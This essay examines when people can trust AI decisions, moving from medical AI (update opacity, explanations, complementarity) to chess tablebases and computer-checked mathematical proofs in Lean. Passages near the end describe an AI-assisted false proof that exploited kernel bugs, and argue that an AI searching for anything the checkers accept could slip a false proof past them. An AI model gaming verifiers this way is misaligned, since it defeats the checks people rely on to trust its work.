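A system's track record may also describe a version that nobody uses any more. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, explains that a system can become less accurate when a hospital changes its record software or when different people move into the area. Even a celebrity's illness can have this effect if it leads many more people to ask to be tested for the same condition. Developers then retrain the system on new data, but a small change in the data can greatly change the system's behaviour.

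A doctor may enter the same findings for two similar patients, one before a system update and one after it, and get two different diagnoses. The newer diagnosis is not always better. Suppose the old version was right in 900 of 1,000 cases and the new one is right in 920, including 855 of the cases the old one got right. The update has then corrected 65 mistakes and introduced 45. A doctor who had learned when to trust the old version may not expect the new mistakes. Hatherley cites research in which an update made people and systems less accurate together until the users adjusted.

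Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for cases where experts can't tell why two versions of a system give different answers. Explaining the current version's answer doesn't remove this opacity, because the doctor wants to know what changed. Testing the new version shows whether the update helped on average, but doesn't remove the opacity either.

The same problem can arise between hospitals. Epic's first model used the same fixed weights at every hospital. The second combines many small decision trees, and each hospital trains it on its own data, so two hospitals can run different models under one name. Local training may help explain the better results, but it also makes a good result at one hospital only indirect evidence about the model at another.

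### When the system contradicts a colleague

Suppose a doctor's colleague with good judgement suspects sepsis, but the system gives no alert. Computational reliabilism seems to imply that the doctor should side with whichever is more reliable. Hatherley objects that it is often unclear whether the colleague or the system is more reliable. This is the reference class problem again, since a system may do better than doctors across the whole population but worse among local patients.

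Even if the doctor knew who was more reliable, always siding with that one would waste information. Suppose the colleague suspects sepsis in 80% of the patients who have it and 10% of those who don't, and makes mistakes independently of the system. With the alert rates used above, the chance of sepsis is:

| Colleague and system | System as accurate as at the first hospital | System as accurate as at the new hospital |
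|---|---|---|
| Colleague suspects sepsis, system gives an alert | 60% | 41% |
| Colleague suspects sepsis, no alert | 14% | 23% |
| Colleague doesn't suspect sepsis, system gives an alert | 4% | 2% |

If a blood test is worth ordering whenever the chance of sepsis is above 3%, a doctor at the first hospital should order one in all three situations. The doctor would skip the test in the third situation by always siding with the colleague, and in the second by always siding with the system. At the new hospital, the alert is weaker evidence, so it no longer justifies a test when the colleague disagrees.

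The doctor can also ask the colleague for reasons. The colleague may have noticed something the system has no data about, such as the patient's skin becoming blotchy. Or both may have relied on the same laboratory result, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than the table suggests. An explanation from the system would help the doctor tell these situations apart, so it can be relevant to premise 3 even when the system's accuracy is well established.

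### The record of doctor and system together

A patient usually receives a decision that a doctor made with an AI system's help, so the accuracy of either one alone may be the wrong measure. Researchers call it complementarity when the two together make fewer errors than the better of them would alone. Ferrario and colleagues propose treating a history of complementarity as a technical indicator of reliability. A patient would then be justified in accepting a diagnosis if the way the doctor and the system work together is reliable.

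A doctor and an AI system achieve complementarity when they make fewer errors together than either makes alone, but this doesn't prove that they are reliable. If the doctor errs in 48% of cases, the system in 45% and the two together in 40%, they achieve complementarity but are still very unreliable. If the system never errs, a doctor who always follows it is perfectly reliable, but complementarity is impossible because the two can't do better than the system alone. The combination can also do better on average but worse for a particular group of patients.

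The proposal's question is the right one for a hospital to ask, because staff who receive too many false alerts may start ignoring all of them, and the system's own record would not show this. But few hospitals may be able to answer it. They would have to record the doctor's opinion, the system's recommendation and the final decision, and a new version of the system could make the results out of date. Ferrario and colleagues also cite an analysis of more than 100 studies in which people working with AI often did better than people alone, but on prediction tasks did worse on average than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

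### Contesting a decision

In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, Smart, James and colleagues (2020) accept that people can be justified in believing an opaque system. An expert birdwatcher may recognise a flycatcher without being able to describe how, and a well-trained program can do the same. But Smart and colleagues argue that decisions with serious consequences for people also need moral justification. The people affected must be able to contest the decision, and someone must be answerable for it.

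They think a reliable black box provides neither, because nobody can argue with it or tell it about extenuating circumstances, so they propose a "wrapper" of human procedures around such systems. Their objection counts only against citing accuracy as the whole justification. A hospital could still use an opaque alert if patients could challenge the decision and a named doctor answered for it.

Smart and colleagues also overstate the problem when they say that opacity prevents people from contesting a model's inputs. If someone has typed a temperature of 40.1 degrees instead of 37.1, a nurse can correct it without understanding the model. Still, a patient's record may contain hundreds of entries, and the nurse would find the mistake sooner if the system showed that the alert depended on the temperature.

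### Justifying a decision without explaining the model

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue that people affected by a system's decision need a justification of the decision more than an explanation of the model. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. For example, an appeals judge asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, not what actually motivated the ruling.

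Babic and colleagues' main example is Tom, whom a system has placed low on the waiting list for a kidney. The hospital could justify his position by comparing how badly patients need a kidney and how long each would probably live with one, and by showing that race played no part. But if the system put 50 white patients in their fifties and in poor health ahead of 50 black patients in their twenties and in good health, they think the order would be hard to justify, even if someone could explain exactly how the system produced it. They conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable system without understanding it.

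This works better for a waiting list than for a sepsis alert. A doctor who gives a patient antibiotics after an alert can justify the treatment by saying that the patient probably has a raised risk of sepsis and that waiting would be dangerous. The doctor can defend the claim about danger without mentioning the system, but the risk estimate still depends on the system's record. Justifiability in this sense addresses premise 4 but not the first three premises.

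Babic and colleagues also imagine a fully transparent and otherwise fair system for allocating organs that reduces a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car. They use it to show that understanding a system doesn't guarantee trust. But the example is also a good argument for explanations, because anyone who can read the rules will spot the problem at once, while someone who sees only the results might need thousands of cases to notice it.

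They are most critical of post hoc explanations, which a second program produces for a model that people can't interpret. One common method, LIME, fits a simple weighted sum to the model's behaviour around a single case. For a sepsis alert, it might show that heart rate contributed most. The fit may hold only near that case, so the weights for one patient may be wrong for the next. Hatherley cites a study in which methods of this general kind gave reassuring explanations even for untrained models.

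*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that an approximation of a system can still help doctors understand it, justify their decisions and make more accurate ones. Experiments can test the claim about accuracy.

### Whether explanations help doctors catch mistakes

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each from a short description and scans. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with advice from GPT-4, an older language model. The advice was either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

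Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12 percentage points more often than those working alone, and 7 points more often than those who got a diagnosis with little explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped them identify and correct GPT-4's mistakes. Their figures for how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 (its first choice, in the case of the list) only partly support this:

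| Advice | GPT-4 right, explanation correct | GPT-4 right, explanation faulty | GPT-4 wrong, explanation correct | GPT-4 wrong, explanation faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 90% | 81% | 25% | 31% |
| List of five diagnoses | 88% | 75% | 63% | 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91% | 94% | No such cases | 30% |

Radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning resisted wrong advice much better than those shown a list, but only about as well as those shown hardly any explanation. They also accepted correct diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning was faulty, which suggests that many weren't checking it closely. The figures for wrong advice with step-by-step reasoning come from only four patients.

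GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80% of cases compared with 75%. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this difference statistically. It had no significant advantage when they kept only the patients for whom GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both right, or both wrong, in every format. GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists, so no group achieved complementarity.

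In a more realistic test, Festor and colleagues asked 38 intensive care doctors to choose drug and fluid doses for a mannequin with simulated sepsis, then showed them recommendations that supposedly came from an AI system. Each doctor saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, with explanations. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The first figure rises to 92% if asking for a senior opinion also counts as catching the danger.

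The explanations probably contributed little to this. Eye-tracking data from 19 of the doctors showed that they looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but not more at the explanations, and they didn't go back to the patient's chart. They may simply have known the doses were wrong. The unsafe doses were extreme, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that doctors might catch subtler errors less often.

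Stopping so many safe recommendations could also become a problem. In the experiment, a third of the recommendations were unsafe, so about 59% of those the doctors stopped were unsafe. If only 1 in 100 were unsafe and the doctors behaved the same way, that share would fall to about 3%.

Explanations may be more useful if they direct doctors to evidence they can check themselves. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* supports this for chest X-rays. Participants judged whether there was fluid around the lungs, and 6 of the 24 AI recommendations they saw were wrong. But each X-ray always came with the same recommendation, so the study can't fully separate the effect of a wrong recommendation from the effect of a hard-to-read X-ray.

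## Checking the decision instead of trusting its source

A radiologist who learns where an AI system found fluid can check that part of the X-ray herself, though she may misread it too. In a few fields, people can go further and establish that a decision is right without relying on the judgement of whoever made it.

### Exact values in chess endgames

An endgame tablebase gives the result of a chess position under perfect play. To build one, a program lists all the positions with a small number of pieces and marks checkmates as lost for the player to move and stalemates as drawn. It then works backwards. A position is won if at least one move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. The program repeats these steps until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws. Since 2018 players have been able to download tables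 for all positions with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. These tables ignore castling.

A correct tablebase entry never changes, unlike Stockfish's estimate for the position before 25.a4. If a grandmaster objects to a tablebase's winning move, the grandmaster is wrong. When a system's error rate is zero, the formula for how much an objection should count gives a zero chance that the move is wrong, however good the critic is.

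Most players probably trust tablebases because they have heard that tablebases are never wrong, which is another argument from reliability. But they could check the table instead. Suppose it also lists the number of moves until mate, counting both players' moves. A position marked as won in five moves must have a move to one marked as lost in four or fewer, and from a position marked as lost in four, every move must lead to one marked as won in three or fewer. A similar test works for draws. If every entry passes, the table is correct, even if someone filled it in by guessing.

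A correct table can still give the wrong result for a game played under different rules. In 2006 Marc Bourzutschky and Yakov Konoval found a seven-piece position in which the stronger side needs 517 moves to force mate or a winning capture. Under tournament rules, either player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. A table computed without this rule correctly lists the position as a win, but a tournament player would only get a draw.

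### Proofs that a program can check

A mathematical proof can be checked in a similar way. For example, the sum of two even numbers is even because the numbers can be written as 2m and 2n, and their sum, 2m + 2n, equals 2(m + n), which is twice a whole number. In a formal proof, every step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and a program can test whether it does, regardless of whether a professor, a student or an AI system wrote the step.

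The best-known program of this kind is Lean. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, a report in Spanish, describes its two parts. A large part translates what people write, with all its shortcuts, into a minimal formal language, and a small part, the kernel, checks the result step by step. Mistakes in the large part do no harm as long as the kernel rejects the faulty proofs that result and someone confirms that the theorem itself was translated correctly.

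Mathematicians turned to such programs because people could not check some proofs with certainty. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. After four years, a panel of twelve referees was only "99% sure" that the proof was correct. Hales started a project to check it by computer, and the project finished in 2014. Even authors with excellent records may want such a check. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) reports that Peter Scholze, one of the world's leading mathematicians, asked Lean's users to validate a complicated new proof. According to Xataka, he was not entirely certain of the theorem himself.

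The classification of finite simple groups has a much longer proof. The theorem lists all of these groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups, the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The proof runs to some 15,000 pages according to Scientific American, or closer to 10,000 by other counts, in hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors. *Big mathematics*, Remmert and Waldecker's history of the project, covers the roles of trust and consensus.

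Even skilled authors can't be relied on to write such a long proof without mistakes. If each page had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of containing a mistake, we would expect 15 of 15,000 pages to contain one, and the chance of having none would be about one in three million (0.999^15,000). Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but experts found a serious gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith didn't fill until 2004.

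Mathematicians who believed the theorem in the meantime were right, but the proof they relied on was incomplete. A formal proof checker should reject a proof with a missing part, even if eminent mathematicians wrote it. If AI agents write a formal proof, nobody needs to know how often they make mistakes, because the checker's kernel should reject any faulty step.

### A proof of 17 million lines

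On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model, and published it as about 17 million lines of Lean code. Xataka's *Han resuelto la conjetura de Riemann, uno de los mayores problemas matemáticos* gives his estimate that the argument would fill more than 250,000 pages in ordinary language. Reading that many pages would take about 50 years at 20 pages every working day.

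Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof within a day. The argument from reliability would have been of little use in judging the proof, since nobody has a track record of proving the Riemann Hypothesis.

A week earlier, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published four questions to ask about any such proof: whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a fault in Lean. According to Xataka, the statement came from Mathlib, dozens of people compiled the code, a separate tool confirmed that it proved that statement, and every kernel accepted it. One kernel, nanoda, took 28 minutes on 80 parallel threads.

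By contrast, outsiders could not check the proof when OpenAI announced a result about Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies much of particle physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* explains that the company said its model had proved that the theory exists in the strict mathematical sense, but withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Until they could see the proof, outsiders had to rely on the record of OpenAI's models and the word of the committee.

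### Has trust only moved to the checker?

One could object that people now trust Lean where they used to trust mathematicians. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko raised a similar worry in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979). The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map without giving two neighbouring regions the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing it to well over a thousand cases and having a computer work through them, which was more than any mathematician could check by hand.

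Tymoczko imagined Simon, a brilliant Martian mathematician who at first gives proofs that others can follow. Later he announces results whose proofs are too long for them, and because he has never been wrong, they begin to accept "Simon says" as a proof. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer has the same form, although we may have better evidence that computers are reliable. He concluded that our knowledge of the four-colour theorem rests partly on experience, as knowledge in the natural sciences does.

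"Simon says" is an argument from reliability, but Lean has accepted a false proof. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you keep halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding one, you always reach 1. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), by Lean's creator, de Moura, the disproof exploited a missing check in the kernel. It also passed a week-old version of nanoda, which had a different bug. The developers had a fix for Lean's kernel an hour after receiving the bug report.

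In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) says he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a false proof that a proof assistant's own kernel had accepted. He compares a second checker to a spare car that you tow everywhere but that doesn't work when you need it. De Moura draws the opposite conclusion, because the false proof had to exploit two unrelated bugs. He adds that a researcher at OpenAI then used AI to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. This is evidence for using a second checker, although the mistakes came from a deliberate search for bugs and not from false proofs that anyone had believed.

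If two proof checkers each wrongly accepted one false proof in a million, and their errors were independent, both would accept only one false proof in a trillion. But an AI system that searches for anything the checkers will accept may find the rare false proof that gets past both. Years of correct results on proofs by honest mathematicians are weak evidence of how the checkers will handle such a system's proofs, just as KataGo's record in ordinary games of Go was weak evidence of how it would play against opponents who knew its weakness.

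### What is left to trust

Even so, accepting a checked proof requires much less trust than accepting an engine's move. An engine must judge an open range of positions well, and nobody can specify the right judgement for each in advance. A kernel applies the same fixed rules to every proof. When it misapplies a rule, people can identify the mistake, correct it and rerun all the old proofs. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, makes a related point about one computer checking another's work. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

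People can also prove properties of the kernel itself. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts holds in a model built from set theory, so a programming mistake in con-leche cannot let a false proof through. The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could still contain bugs, so a colleague of de Moura's used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. Both kernels accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

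Some assumptions remain. The proof about con-leche assumes that set theory is consistent. An assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that no consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, which is slightly circular, though anyone can recheck it with a different kernel. Computers can also malfunction. Tymoczko was right that knowledge from a computer-checked proof depends partly on experience, but so does the knowledge of a reader who relies on memory of the earlier pages of a long proof.

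A kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. This mattered when Claude solved the invariant subspace problem in December 2026. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, a space with lengths and angles, maps some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. Mathematicians had known counterexamples for decades in the wider class of Banach spaces, so another one there would not have settled the problem. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) traced every term in the formal statement and confirmed that it was about Hilbert spaces. People can do this even when the proof is enormous, as with the Riemann hypothesis, where the code has 17 million lines but the statement that experts had to check fits on one.

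### Correct proofs that nobody understands

ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt as saying that the proof is "exceedingly likely to be correct" but that no human understands it yet. Unlike an engine's record, the proof contains the reasons the theorem is true, but a person who confirmed a thousand of its steps might still not know the main argument. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports a lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao described solving problems as only a means to broader ends. Mathematicians who want ideas they can use elsewhere still have to extract them from the proof.

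A written paper may be of limited help in checking a result. OpenAI released its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as a paper with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the paper and the Lean proof don't correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean proof does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Someone who reads the paper is therefore not reading the argument that Lean checked, and the paper could contain a mistake even though Lean accepted the proof.

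### When checking is possible

To check a decision completely, people need an exact standard for a right decision, all the facts it refers to, and enough time. Chess and mathematics provide the first two, but there may not be enough time even in chess. To confirm that a move forces mate on the next move, someone has to find a checkmate after each of the opponent's possible replies, perhaps 30. If the opponent can make five replies before mate, there are about 24 million sequences of replies (30^5), and checking only a few of them gives partial evidence at best.

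Claims that a decision is the best one are especially hard to check. A courier can easily confirm that a route is 480 km long. To confirm that no shorter route exists, the courier has to rule out all the others, and ten stops can be visited in about 3.6 million different orders.

Clinicians can check parts of a decision. If the limit for a drug is 15 mg per kilogram, a pharmacist can confirm that 300 mg is not too much for a 20 kg child. Nobody can confirm in the same way that the child needs the drug. A laboratory test may settle the diagnosis later, but a doctor who suspects sepsis has to act before the result arrives. Afterwards, the doctor sees how the child did on the treatment but not how the child would have done without it.

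A court can check whether a claim arrived before the deadline and whether a sentence is below the legal maximum. But "reasonable care" has no exact definition, and the facts often come from witnesses. A program could confirm that a verdict follows from the judge's findings, but if a witness lied, the verdict may still be wrong.

Strategic decisions depend on what other people will do. An army's planners can calculate whether the trucks have enough fuel to reach a bridge, and drop the plan if they don't. But to decide whether taking the bridge is wise, they have to guess how the enemy will respond, and unlike a chess player, they can't list every possible response.
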